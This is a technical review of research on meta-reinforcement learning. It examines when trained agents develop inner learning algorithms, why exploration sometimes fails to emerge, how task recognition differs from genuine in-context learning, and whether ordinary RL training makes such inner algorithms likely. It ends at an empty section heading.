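An agent can have informative observations, a lasting memory and thousands of varied training tasks, and still finish training with a fixed behavior that it doesn't adapt to the task at hand. Sometimes the fixed behavior is the best policy, because learning within the task would lose more reward than it gains. In other cases adapting would earn much more reward, but training doesn't produce an agent that adapts.

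### When there is too little time to learn

*Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020) works out when a fixed behaviour beats learning on a two-armed slot machine. The safe arm always pays 0. The risky arm has an average payout $\mu$, drawn afresh for each machine from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation $\sigma_p$. Individual payouts vary around $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma_l$. The agent gets $T$ pulls on each machine, which the researchers call its lifetime. The risky arm loses money on average on most machines, and the agent can find the exceptions only by pulling it, usually at a loss.

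Suppose the agent pulls the risky arm $n$ times, estimates $\mu$, and then keeps to whichever arm looks better. Its expected total reward is

$$V(n)=-n+(T-n)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\hat\mu_n,0)\big]$$

where $\hat\mu_n$ is its estimate of $\mu$ after $n$ pulls, taking the distribution of machines into account. The first term is the average cost of exploring. The second is the benefit of being able to choose the risky arm when it looks good. If $V(n)$ is negative for every $n$ above zero, the agent should pull the safe arm from the start and learn nothing. Lange and Sprekeler found the boundary numerically, since it has no simple formula.

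The calculation is easiest when payouts don't vary, because a single pull then reveals $\mu$. With $\sigma_p=1$, the risky arm is the better one on 16% of machines, and being able to choose it adds about 0.083 per pull on average. The exploratory pull gives up 1 on average, so exploring raises the expected total only if the lifetime is at least 14 pulls. That minimum falls to 4 pulls with $\sigma_p=2$ and rises to 237 with $\sigma_p=0.5$.

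When payouts are noisy, the agent needs more pulls to learn which arm is better. With $\sigma_p=1$ and 100 pulls per machine, the best plan earns about 7.2 if there is no noise and 2.3 if $\sigma_l=1$. If $\sigma_l=3$, any fixed amount of exploration loses reward on average, so the agent should ignore the risky arm even though it is the better one on 16% of machines. With the same noise but 1,000 pulls per machine, it is worth exploring for about 20 pulls, and the plan earns about 25 in total. These figures assume that the agent decides in advance how long to explore. Exploring might be worthwhile in somewhat more cases if the agent could stop early after bad results.

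This machine can have all four of Sharkey's ingredients, and the hidden variable does affect which arm is best. But the agent would lose at least as much reward learning the variable as it would gain from knowing it.

To test whether trained networks follow this boundary, Lange and Sprekeler trained recurrent networks by the RL² method with many combinations of $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_l$. They tested the networks on machines where the safe arm was better and counted pulls of the risky arm as exploration. The networks explored roughly where the theory predicted, and the boundary moved as predicted when the lifetime changed. In one example where not learning was the better strategy according to the theory, the trained network always pulled the safe arm, even on machines where the risky arm was better.

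Close to the boundary, the outcome depended on chance. The researchers trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting points, in a setting where learning was slightly better than not learning. Some explored and adapted, while others never tried the risky arm. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 behaved similarly. The same ingredients can therefore produce an inner algorithm in one training run and a fixed habit in another, and averaging over runs would hide the difference.

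The lifetime also mattered in a small maze with three rewards. The smallest was always in the same place, the medium one was in one of five places, and the largest in one of eleven. Agents trained with short lifetimes walked to the small reward over and over. Agents with longer lifetimes looked for the medium reward, and those with the longest looked for the large one. Agents also earned less per step when tested with a different lifetime from the one used in training. The time an agent spends on each task therefore affects whether it learns to adapt, but none of the published lists includes it.

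### Removing structure, memory and long-range credit

In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) proposed three conditions under which an agent will learn to explore without an exploration bonus. The task must recur, so that what the agent learns in one episode is useful in the next. The agent's memory must span episodes. Training must also credit actions for rewards that arrive in later episodes, which they call long-horizon credit assignment.

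They tested each condition by weakening it. Their agent was Llama 3.2 3B, a pretrained language model, which they fine-tuned with a standard RL algorithm on records of random play. The two tasks were a three-armed bandit and Frozen Lake, a grid where the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. In the table, 0 is the score of an agent that acts at random and 1 is the score of one that knows the task in advance. The first row is the full set-up, and each later row changes one thing.

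| Change | Three-armed bandit | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| None (30 episodes per task on average, 1,024 tokens of context) | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 episodes per task | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 episodes per task | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 episode per task | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| 256 tokens of context | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| 128 tokens | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| 64 tokens | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| 32 tokens | −0.052 | Not reported |
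| No credit for later episodes | Little change | 0.408 |

The results for memory are the clearest. Both agents did no better than chance when their context was too short. Frozen Lake needed a longer context because each of its episodes takes up more tokens. The bandit agent's higher score with 256 tokens may be noise, since the confidence intervals overlap.

The trained agent's falling scores on recurring tasks don't show how far it stopped exploring. When tasks are shorter, any learner has less time to use what it finds out, so its score falls even if it explores in the same way. Thompson sampling, which has a fixed rule for exploring, dropped from 0.614 to −0.066 over the same range.

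The agent did not need long-horizon credit in the bandit task. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that a transformer's estimates of the next reward shift with incidental details of its context. The agent would then behave as if it were drawing at random from the plausible payouts of each arm, which is how Thompson sampling explores. In support, they gave the agent different random histories and found that its choices on one machine varied widely at first but became more uniform with experience. They acknowledge that they have not established the mechanism theoretically.

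Part of the result may have a simpler explanation. When trying another arm sacrifices no immediate reward, training that looks only one step ahead can produce the same behaviour as training that looks further. On the two-armed machine from earlier, for example, staying after a win and switching after a loss maximises the next reward and is also the best policy over both pulls. One-step training would fail on the eleven-lever machine, where the informative lever gives less reward than the others.

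In Frozen Lake, removing credit for later episodes cut the score from 0.670 to 0.408. The agent could still learn to search for the goal, because reaching it brought a reward in the same episode, but it got no credit for exploration that helped only in later episodes.

These experiments are weak evidence about how an inner algorithm first arises. A pretrained language model may already be able to learn from its context, and the researchers also filled that context with random play before each test. They conclude that recurring tasks and memory are necessary for exploration to emerge but may not be sufficient.

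### When exploring and using information depend on each other

An agent can also fail to adapt even when it has plenty of time and training gives credit for later rewards. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) describes a chicken-and-egg problem. A robot cook in an unfamiliar kitchen doesn't benefit from finding the ingredients until it can cook with them, and it can't learn to cook with them until it has found them. At the start of training it can do neither, so the reward provides little signal for learning either skill.

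The eleven-lever machine shows how this can hold training back. An agent that picks at random among the first ten levers earns an average total of 7 over five pulls. If it instead starts with the informative lever, uses the clue correctly on a fraction $q$ of machines and chooses at random on the rest, its average total is $6.15+14.4q$. Early in training $q$ is close to zero, so pulling the informative lever lowers the reward and training discourages it. Pulling it raises the average reward only once $q$ passes about 6%.

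Meanwhile, the agent may discover an easier strategy, which is to try the ten ordinary levers one by one and stay with the one that pays 5. This earns 11 on average. Starting with the informative lever and falling back on this search when the clue goes unused earns $8.55+12q$, so $q$ now has to exceed about 20% for the informative lever to be worth pulling. Always using the clue would earn 20.55, but an agent that has settled on the easier strategy gets little practice with the clue. Wang and colleagues' 2016 agent nevertheless learned to use the informative lever, so the easier strategy doesn't always prevent an agent from learning the better one.

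Liu and colleagues prove that learning to explore can take a long time even when exploring loses no reward. In their simplest example, the agent makes one choice in a first episode, where reward doesn't count, and another in a second episode, where it does. One of the first choices reveals which task the agent is in, but the agent still has to learn a separate response for every task. Until it has, the revealing choice looks no better than the others, so a learner that mostly takes the action with the highest estimated value will make that choice only occasionally, by chance.

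Their alternative, DREAM, gives each training task an identifying number. One policy learns to act well given the relevant information about the task, while another learns to explore in a way that recovers this information. Neither policy has to be good before the other can learn. In a more general version of the example, RL² can still find the best policy, but Liu and colleagues prove that it needs more training samples than DREAM by a factor that grows at least as fast as $|\mathcal{A}|^{H}|\mathcal{M}|$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, $H$ the number of steps in an episode and $|\mathcal{M}|$ the number of tasks.

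They also tested neural networks in a grid world where coloured buses led to different places in different tasks. The agent could learn the destinations by riding the buses or, in one version, by visiting a map. After a million steps of training, DREAM explored optimally. E-RL², a variant of RL², earned no more than the best possible agent that didn't explore.

The problem is worse when exploring reduces immediate reward. In *First-Explore, then Exploit*, Norman and Clune (2023) built three sets of tasks where an agent has to accept losses at first to get more reward later.

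| Task | RL² | First-Explore | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit with one guaranteed arm | 56.1 | 127.7 | Thompson sampling: 123.3 |
| Dark treasure rooms | 0.2 | 2.0 | Random actions: −5.5 |
| Ray maze | 0 | 0.47 | Best possible: at most 0.64 |

In the bandit, one arm always gave a reward of 0.5. The other arms averaged 0 across machines, but the best of them on a given machine could give much more than 0.5. Four of the five RL² runs learned to pull only the guaranteed arm, for a total reward of exactly 50 over 100 pulls.

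In the treasure rooms, the agent moved around a grid without seeing the items in it, and two thirds of them carried a penalty. Trying an item lost the agent 1 point on average, while being able to revisit it if it was good added an average of only a third of a point per later episode. Exploring therefore increased the total reward only if the agent reliably returned to good items more than three times. In the ray maze, the agent could see three objects but not whether they were treasures or traps. In all five RL² runs, the agent learned to spin on the spot, so it avoided every trap but scored zero.

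First-Explore is Norman and Clune's own method. It trains one policy to explore and another to exploit, then combines them after training. The exploring policy is rewarded for how well the exploiting policy does next, so it isn't penalized for its own losses. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the gap in the table doesn't measure the effect of separating exploration from exploitation alone.

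Norman and Clune tested the cause better by removing the penalty for exploring. When they lowered the guaranteed arm's reward from 0.5 to 0, RL² learned to explore and earned a high reward, even though the machines now gave less reward overall. RL² also did much better in the treasure rooms once they removed the penalties. The network, its memory and its inputs were already adequate, but RL² had failed to adapt because exploring reduced its reward before it had learned to use what it found.

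An RL² agent stuck on the guaranteed arm behaves the same way as one of Lange and Sprekeler's networks that never tries the risky arm. That behavior is the best policy for a network on the non-learning side of their boundary, but the RL² agent would have more than doubled its reward by exploring. Telling whether a fixed habit is a training failure therefore requires knowing how much an adaptive agent could have earned.

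Norman and Clune raise the same concern about AdA, an agent DeepMind trained on billions of tasks. Its developers reported that it always tried to maximise its score on the current attempt. Its success may therefore depend on tasks where exploring doesn't lower that score, though Norman and Clune did not test this.

### Adaptation that appears and then fades

An agent may also learn to adapt and later lose the ability, as some of Wurgaft and colleagues' transformers did on prediction tasks.

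Reward could drive the same change in an RL agent whose inputs identify the task. On the two-armed machines with serial numbers, an agent might first learn to stay after a win and switch after a loss, which earns 1.32 on average over two pulls if the arms pay 90% and 10% of the time. Memorising the good arm for each number takes longer to learn but earns 1.8. Once the agent relied on memorised answers and ignored payouts, it would average 1.0 on an unfamiliar machine, even though its training score had risen throughout.

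This is still a prediction about RL agents. The nearest evidence is the cart-and-pole world model whose earlier checkpoint performed better on new versions, but that network learned by prediction, not from reward.

### What has been proved

Two recent papers prove that an inner RL algorithm can be an optimum of RL training, under strong assumptions. Both concern policy evaluation, in which the network predicts how much reward will follow from each state while someone else's fixed policy chooses the actions. A standard method for this is temporal difference (TD) learning, which moves the estimate for one state towards the reward received plus the estimate for the next state:

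$$w\leftarrow w+\alpha\sum_i\big(R_i+\gamma\,w^\top\phi'_i-w^\top\phi_i\big)\,\phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is a list of numbers describing a state, $\phi'_i$ describes the next state, $R_i$ is the reward, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The estimated value of a state is $w^\top\phi$, so learning means improving $w$.

In *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) studied a simplified transformer whose layers share the same weights. Earlier work had found that, with a certain pattern of weights, each layer performs one TD update on the data in the context. Wang et al. prove that, with this pattern, the network's predictions approach the true values as the number of layers grows to infinity.

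Their second theorem is about training. They measure loss by the size of the average weight update that the outer algorithm would make. This loss can't be negative, and they prove that it approaches zero for the TD pattern as the number of layers $L$ goes to infinity, because the prediction error shrinks like $\gamma^L$ while the gradient that multiplies it grows no faster than $L^2$. In the limit, a network that already had these weights would on average keep them.

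The theorem doesn't show that training reaches these weights from a random start, or that no other weights have zero loss. It also guarantees little for networks of ordinary depth. With $\gamma=0.9$ and constants left out, the leading part of the bound is still about 20 at 30 layers and doesn't fall below 1 until about 76 layers.

The experiments give more direct support. Wang, Chandra and Zhang trained 30-layer networks on 20,000 small tasks and found the predicted pattern, with some noise, in the average over 20 runs. The same pattern appeared when they replaced TD in the outer algorithm with Monte Carlo learning, which uses the total reward that followed each state. The inner algorithm was still TD, so the network had not copied the procedure that trained it.

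Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*, replaced the many layers with a single layer that writes out intermediate results. At each step, the network adds a new estimate of $w$ to its context and reads it back at the next. With suitable weights, each step is again one TD update. If $E_k$ is the error after $k$ steps and $n$ is the number of transitions in the context, they prove a bound of the form

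$$E_k\le C\big[(1-c)^k E_0+\varepsilon_n^2\big]$$

with high probability, provided the context is long enough. Here $C$ and $c$ are constants, with $c$ between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon_n^2$ falls roughly in proportion to $1/n$. Longer reasoning reduces the first term quickly but can't reduce the second, which depends on how much the network has experienced.

This result is more realistic in one respect, because Xie and colleagues need only a record of what happened, while Wang, Chandra and Zhang's theorems assume that the context lists every state with its exact average successor. Xie and colleagues also prove that the TD weights minimise a training loss in the limit, in their case as the number of reasoning steps goes to infinity. But their proof takes all the training records from a single task, so it can't show why a variety of tasks would matter. The network in their experiments did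 train on 5,000 tasks, and it developed the predicted weights.

Both analyses also leave out the softmax function that standard transformers use to decide which parts of the context to attend to, and both fix most of the weights in advance when proving their results about training. Xie and colleagues mention a concurrent paper that handles softmax. More importantly, the networks only make predictions. Their outputs don't affect what data they receive, so they never have to give up reward to gain information, which RL² failed to do on Norman and Clune's tasks.

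## Does the trained network really learn, or does it recognise tasks it already knows?

A network that runs TD updates on its context can estimate values in an environment unlike any from training, because the update works on whatever data the network receives. Many of the agents described so far could succeed with a simpler method, such as storing a response for each version of a slot machine and identifying which version they face. Both kinds of agent improve while their weights stay frozen, so the frozen-weight test can't distinguish them.

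### Locating a task and learning a new one

In the 2020 debate about Botvinick's interview, Abram Demski distinguished a network that has learned a general-purpose learning algorithm from one that has "merely" learned a very good model of how later observations depend on earlier ones. He called what the second network does task location, and one of his examples was GPT-3 doing arithmetic. The blogger nostalgebraist had argued that worked sums in the input probably don't teach GPT-3 arithmetic and only indicate that the task is arithmetic.

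Demski used a weather example to show that the difference between recognising a known task and learning is gradual. In the example, a network predicts whether each day will be rainy or sunny in a series of increasingly complicated worlds.

1. Rain always lasts exactly two days. The network learns this rule, and few people would say that it learns anything new when it sees a rainy day.
2. Rain today makes rain tomorrow more likely. A single rainy day now improves the network's predictions of further rain, which looks a little like learning from one example.
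3. The longer a rainy spell has lasted, the more likely it is to continue. The network's predictions on rainy days keep improving as it sees more of them.
4. The rules themselves drift. Sometimes rain and sun alternate, sometimes long spells become more likely to end, and sometimes a pattern such as rain, rain, sun repeats. The network has to work out which rule currently holds, much as a general learning algorithm would.

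At every stage the network has only a good model of the weather. Demski suggested that at some level of complexity, a general procedure for adapting may become easier to learn than all the specific patterns. He leaned towards thinking the distinction was meaningful, but had no idea which side the DeepMind agents fell on. Another participant thought the difference was a continuous spectrum, more like that between warm and hot water than between water and ice.

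The belief calculation supports the idea of a spectrum, because an ideal reasoner only ever updates probabilities over the task instances it considers possible. With two possible machines, most people would call this recognition. But suppose an arm's chance of paying can be any number between 0 and 1, all equally likely. After $s$ payouts and $f$ failures, the ideal estimate of that chance is

$$\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

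Formally, the agent is still working out which of infinitely many known machines it faces, but this is also an ordinary way to learn the odds from data.

The practical difference appears when the agent meets a task it had treated as impossible. Under Bayes' rule, a task that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, whatever the evidence. For example, an agent trained on machines where one arm pays out 90% of the time and the other 10% keeps the running count described earlier, and pulls the left arm whenever the count is zero or above. Suppose this agent is then given a machine whose left arm pays out 60% of the time and whose right arm pays out 90%.

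The left arm wins more often than it loses, so the count tends to rise, and the agent treats this as growing evidence that left is the better arm. A third of the time, the count never falls below zero and the agent never tries the right arm. If it does switch, it has a one in nine chance of losing often enough on the right arm to switch back. Overall, it settles on the worse arm 36% of the time, and further experience never corrects this. An agent that kept a separate record for each arm and continued to try both occasionally would find the better one.

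### Behaviour that looks like planning

Wang and colleagues wrote in 2016 that their network's dynamics "implement a second, quite separate RL procedure". One of their experiments tested whether this procedure was model-free, like the outer algorithm, or model-based. A model-free learner raises or lowers the value of an action according to the rewards that follow it, whereas a model-based learner predicts where its actions will lead and chooses accordingly.

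They borrowed the two-step task, which neuroscientists use to distinguish model-based from model-free learning. In each round, the agent chooses action A or action B. Action A leads to state X 75% of the time and to state Y otherwise, and action B has the reverse probabilities. One state gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. The state with the higher chance of reward can change between episodes, but each action's probabilities of leading to X and Y stay the same.

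Suppose the agent chooses B, happens to land in X, and gets a reward. A simple model-free learner becomes more likely to repeat B. A model-based learner switches to A because A leads to X more reliably. Switching is better because X is now the good state with probability 0.9, so A has an expected reward of 0.66 and B only 0.34.

The trained agent's choices followed the model-based pattern. But Wang and colleagues warned that a model-free system with a suitable representation of the situation can produce the same pattern, and they suspected that their network worked this way. This is plausible because the task has only two instances, and the weights can store the odds of reaching each state because those odds never change. A network could keep a running count of the evidence for X and choose A whenever the count is positive, which would produce the model-based pattern without predicting where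 any action leads.

### A learning rate that changes

A second experiment used slot machines whose odds jumped during an episode, often in some episodes and rarely in others. The agent could tell which kind of episode it was in only from its own rewards. To measure how quickly it revised its opinion of an arm, Wang and colleagues fitted a standard psychological model, the Rescorla–Wagner rule, to its choices:

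$$V\leftarrow V+\alpha\,(r-V)$$

Here $V$ is the estimated value of the chosen arm, $r$ is the reward and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. A higher $\alpha$ gives recent rewards more weight.

The model fitted the network's choices better when $\alpha$ could differ between blocks of ten episodes, and the estimates of $\alpha$ were higher in the volatile episodes. As a check, the researchers fitted the same model to an agent with a fixed $\alpha$, and letting $\alpha$ vary didn't improve the fit. The network also lost less reward than that agent, even though the agent used the best fixed $\alpha$ for these machines. The rule didn't describe the network exactly, since the fit improved further when the researchers allowed for occasional choices unrelated to the estimated values.

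The weights were fixed, as in the similar experiment from 2018, so they can't account for the change. But training had included both stable and volatile episodes, and an ideal reasoner that considered only those two possibilities would also learn faster after signs of volatility. The result therefore shows that the network had learned a fairly rich model of its machines, but not that it could handle a kind of machine that was absent from training.

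### New odds and new pictures

Wang and colleagues came closer to testing this by training agents on one set of machines and testing them on another. Agents trained on machines with odds of 90% and 10%, or 75% and 25%, also did well when the odds could be any pair that added up to 100%. On the hard machines, with odds of 60% and 40%, they did as well as agents trained on those machines, or slightly better.

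This doesn't require a new strategy, because following the running count is the best policy whenever the two arms' odds add up to 100%. An agent that learned this rule from two machines can use it on all the others. Training on linked arms hurt performance on machines whose arms had independent odds, as one would expect from the 60% and 90% example.

Another task, adapted from Harry Harlow's experiments with monkeys in the 1940s, shows that a trained agent can adapt to new material. The agent saw two photographs and chose one by turning its gaze towards it. One photograph earned 1 point and the other lost 1 point, and they swapped sides at random over up to ten trials. The test photographs had never appeared in training, so the agent could not have already learned which one earned the point. From the second trial on, it always chose the rewarded photograph, whichever it had picked first.

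The agent had to learn which of two photographs was good, but it could rely on stored knowledge that one of them was good and would stay good. Only 43% of training runs reached the maximum score, even with the best settings and the larger of two architectures.

### A comparison with the brain

The DeepMind group's 2018 paper proposed that the prefrontal cortex works in a similar way. Dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward, would help to slowly adjust the connections between neurons, like the outer algorithm. The resulting network's activity would then carry out a second, faster kind of learning.

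Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, tested this idea in mice, focusing on part of the prefrontal cortex. The mice chose between two water spouts whose reward odds changed without warning every 60 to 80 trials. Over many sessions, they became better at following the rewards. In some mice, the researchers used light to block an enzyme, which prevented connections in that region from strengthening. These mice improved more slowly.

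Blocking the enzyme in mice that were already experts made no detectable difference to how they adapted within a session, but silencing the region's activity largely stopped past rewards from influencing their next choices. These results fit the proposed division between slow changes in connections and fast changes in activity, although the enzyme block left some other kinds of connection change intact. The mice practised the same task throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether the faster process would also work on an unfamiliar one.

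### Comparing a trained memory with an ideal one

Several inner algorithms could produce the same behaviour, so some researchers have examined the network's memory. Mikulik and colleagues treated the trained agent and the Bayes-optimal agent as two machines, each with an internal state that changes with every input. Machine A simulates machine B if B's states can be consistently translated into states of A. When the two machines start in corresponding states and receive the same input, they must produce the same output and move to corresponding states.

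Exact simulation is too strict a test for neural networks, so the researchers trained a small separate network to translate one machine's states into the other's. They measured how closely the translated states matched the second machine's real states, and how closely the resulting outputs matched the first machine's. They ran the test in both directions, on ten prediction tasks and four bandits for which they could calculate the best strategy. They trained the bandit agents with RL, and each task lasted 20 steps.

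The Bayes-optimal agent simulated the trained one very well. When the trained agent simulated the Bayes-optimal one, the states still matched closely but the outputs were less accurate. Mikulik and colleagues suggest that the trained network kept more of its history than it needed. For example, an ideal agent that counts heads and tails is in the same state after heads, tails, heads as after tails, heads, heads. A trained network may be in a different state after each sequence, and a translation from the ideal state can give only one of them.

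On the bandits, the states of untrained networks often matched the ideal states about as well as those of trained networks did, which is why the outputs matter too. The researchers think that a large random recurrent network already reaches a different state for each history, much like the random LSTM in the timing experiment. The translation can then recover the ideal state from the network's state, even though the network has not learned to use that information.

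For some of these bandits, each arm's probability of reward could be any number between 0 and 1. Matching the ideal agent on these tasks required estimating those probabilities from results, which takes much more than choosing between two stored answers. However, the ideal agent in each comparison started with the same task distribution as the trained network, and the test tasks also came from that distribution. The match is therefore weak evidence of how the network would perform on other tasks.

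### When there are only two tasks to recognise

Alver and Precup made a different comparison in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*. They trained an ordinary RL² agent and a second agent, RL¹, whose memory they wiped after every episode. RL¹ therefore couldn't carry a learning process from one episode to the next, but they told it which task it was in from the second episode onwards. They reasoned that if the two agents behaved alike, RL² must be carrying a belief about which task it was in.

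The agents behaved alike in both test environments. In a bandit where one arm always paid 1 and the other always paid 0, they averaged a total reward of 9.5 over ten pulls, which is what one guess followed by nine correct choices earns on average. In a corridor with a goal at the left or right end, both agents searched in the first episode and went straight to the goal in the second.

This result was almost inevitable in these environments, because each had only two tasks, the first episode revealed which one the agent faced, and nothing else was worth remembering. The experiment shows that recognising the task is enough in such cases, but it can't show what a network does after training on a wide range of tasks.

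Alver and Precup also use the belief account to explain the two-step result. They argue that a network needs a model of the task to update its belief correctly, so model-based behaviour is expected. In that task, though, the probabilities of moving to each state never vary, so they cancel out of the belief update, and the running count is enough to choose an action.

### A strategy that is neither model-free nor model-based

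Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, examined how a small transformer solved harder problems. They used supervised learning to train it to predict the best next action from its current location and a record of exploratory moves through an unfamiliar environment. A fixed exploratory policy had produced the records.

In one set of environments, the network had to find a reward on a 5-by-5 grid. A list of ten numbers identified each square. These lists and the reward's position varied between tasks, and the test grids used entirely new lists. The network performed almost optimally once its record included one visit to the reward. It took shortcuts in more than 60% of test simulations, compared with 2% for a random policy, and often passed through squares that were not in its record.

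The other environments were mazes shaped like branching trees. The training trees were randomly generated, and the test tree was complete, with seven layers and 127 locations. The network again learned quickly and outperformed standard model-free learners trained on the same records.

To find out how it did this, Fang and Rajan looked for signs of the two standard strategies, model-free learning and planning. A standard model-free learner would need an estimate of future reward at each location. In the tree mazes, they could reliably read such estimates from the network's activations only within two or three steps of the reward, too close to guide it through the whole maze. On the grid, the estimates matched straight-line distance to the goal better than they matched the values of the actual moves. A planner would need to retrieve the steps between its location and the goal. But when they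 cut off the network's access to those steps at the moment of decision, it still chose correctly.

On the grid, the network appeared to combine neighbouring steps into a map, calculate the direction of the goal, and move that way. In the tree mazes, it appeared to mark the steps in its record that were on the route between the root and the reward. It used those marks to choose a branch at the few locations where it had to, and elsewhere went back towards the root. Going back was a good default because only 6 of the 127 locations called for a left or right branch. In both cases, the network did much of the calculation while processing the record and stored the results for later use.

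So the network learned a good deal about each new environment, including which list of numbers belonged to which square, but it also relied on features that all the environments shared. For example, heading straight for the goal works on an open grid but could lead to a dead end if there were walls. The network was trained on correct actions and never had to collect its own experience, so this is only indirect evidence about what RL produces. It does show that a trained network can do something other than recognise a stored task, follow a standard RL algorithm or plan a route.

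### Tasks from outside the training distribution

If an agent had learned a general learning algorithm, it should improve on unfamiliar tasks as well as familiar ones. Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested this by training agents on one range of tasks and giving them tasks from another. They scored each agent as

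$$\frac{R_{\text{adapted}}-R_{\text{untrained}}}{R_{\text{scratch}}-R_{\text{untrained}}}$$

where $R_{\text{adapted}}$ is the agent's reward after adapting to the new task. The other two terms are the rewards of a network with random weights, before and after training on that task alone. A score of 0 is therefore no better than an untrained network, and a score of 1 matches one trained from scratch.

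The table compares RL² with fixed weights, RL² with further weight updates, and MAML, which adapts by gradient steps from trained starting weights.

| Change from training to test | RL², fixed weights | RL², updated weights | MAML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in a different quarter of a circle | −0.49 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| The same, with reward only near the goal | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Robot must run at a different range of speeds | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
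| Running at a set speed, then running as far as possible | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Cheetah-like robot to ant-like robot, or the reverse | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.91 |

With fixed weights, RL² barely adapted. In the first row, the reward at every step was the negative distance to the goal, so a general search procedure could have followed it to any part of the circle. But the agent did worse than an untrained network, as one would expect if it kept heading towards the quarter where it had always found goals.

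The comparison is somewhat unfair to the fixed-weight agents, because they had only a few episodes to adapt, while the others trained for millions of steps. The training ranges were also narrow, and training with goals in only one quarter of a circle doesn't reward an agent for learning to search the rest. The scores are therefore good evidence that RL² need not produce a general learner, but they don't show how far an agent with much broader training could adapt.

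The successful cases suggest that what varies in training matters as much as the amount of variation. The photographs in Harlow's task and the lists of numbers in Fang and Rajan's grids changed from episode to episode, and in both experiments the network could handle new examples of what had varied. Xiong and colleagues tested agents outside the range of variation in training or, in the last two rows, on a change in the task itself.

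Updating the weights on the new task helped RL² in every row, but this meant relying on the outer algorithm again. When the goal moved to another quarter of the circle, the updated RL² agents usually took longer to reach their best performance than networks that started from random weights. Earlier training more often saved time when the new task was to run a robot at slightly different speeds. Someone also has to decide when to start the updates. Xiong and colleagues found that leaving them on all the time could slightly reduce performance on familiar tasks.

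Even weight updates fail if the agent never collects useful experience. In the second row, the agent received a reward only when it was close to the goal. MAML agents explored only in the direction where they had found goals in training, so they never received a reward from the new goal. Because every reward was zero, their gradients were zero and their weights did not change.

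## Are these the normal conditions of RL training?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers gave the agent something to work out by redrawing the odds of slot machines, shuffling barcodes or moving goals. If inner algorithms appear only when the task distribution is deliberately built this way, anyone who doesn't want one can avoid doing so. But Sharkey argued in his post for Conjecture that ordinary RL training already meets the conditions, which would make RL² "pretty much inevitable in most interesting settings".

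### The case for the default

He argues that reward usually comes from particular states of the environment, such as standing at an exit, and that most agents can observe those states. Agents can usually also observe how the environment changes after they act. This is true of most games and robotics tasks, although the observations still have to reveal which action is best in the current instance.

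On memory, he argues that the real world is only partly visible, so an agent that remembers will outperform one that doesn't, and the most capable and useful systems should therefore have memory. This is a prediction about what people will build, and it doesn't apply to every kind of RL training. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes Procgen, a set of 16 games with procedurally generated levels. It reports that agents in the older Atari games generally need only the last few frames to play optimally. In Procgen's default games, recurrent agents do about as well as non-recurrent ones. The designers intended this so they could study other difficulties separately. Some of the games also have variants, with larger worlds and more dead ends, that agents can solve reliably only by using memory.

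The argument depends mostly on the claim about task distributions. Sharkey says that most "individual" tasks are actually narrow distributions of tasks, and he gives three reasons why solving one particular maze is an example. The agent may start from a random position. Its recurrent memory may start in a random state. Its policy may choose actions partly at random, so it can reach the same spot after many sequences of moves.

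### Three ways for one maze to vary

If an agent can see its own position in the maze, a random start doesn't hide any information from it. Its weights can store one move for each square, and those moves work from any start, so the agent gets no extra reward for adapting.

A random initial memory state adds even less. It doesn't change where the walls are, so it has no bearing on the best move, and the agent has to learn to ignore it as noise. Training can produce an inner algorithm only if there is variation that the agent can exploit.

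A random policy gives the agent more possible histories, but whether those histories matter depends on what the agent can see. Suppose the agent makes a random move one time in ten and so wanders into a side corridor. It sees where it is and walks back. The same list of moves produces this behaviour, even though it looks like a response to experience, because the list includes the squares in the side corridor. If the agent saw only the nearest walls, it might have to remember how it got there, and its random moves would make a record of past actions more useful.

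Sharkey calls the argument "admittedly somewhat pedantic" and accepts that it blurs the boundary between RL² and an agent that merely adjusts during a task. This concession weakens his argument, because if walking back out of a side corridor counts as RL², then RL² is everywhere, but most of it has little in common with an agent that works out the odds of an unfamiliar slot machine.

### A house the agent cannot see

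His maze is a better example when the agent can't tell where it is. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent agents to walk to a given point in simulated copies of real houses. The agents had no vision, touch or hearing. At each step they received the goal's position and their own position and heading, all measured from their starting point in that episode. Because the starting point changed between episodes, the same coordinates could fall in a doorway in one episode and inside a wall in the next, so even a house from training was unfamiliar in practice.

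The agents reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes in new houses. Without memory, they almost never reached it, and their performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps. They had no collision sensor, but a simple classifier could detect from their memory, with 98% accuracy, whether they had hit something on their last move.

Wijmans and colleagues also took the memory of an agent that had finished a route, copied it into a second agent, and gave that agent the same route. The second agent did much better than it would have without the copy, and it typically skipped the detours the first agent had made. So the first agent had evidently learned something about the house during the episode, and not just how to follow walls.

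When they instead trained an agent in a single house with one fixed coordinate system, it memorised the shortest paths. It succeeded in every episode in that house and failed in every episode elsewhere. This setup is close to Sharkey's maze with a random start, and training stored the solution in the agent's weights.

The comparison changes both the number of houses and the coordinates, so it doesn't separate their effects. A more direct test of his claim would use one house but measure the coordinates from each new starting point.

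### Why new environments are partly hidden

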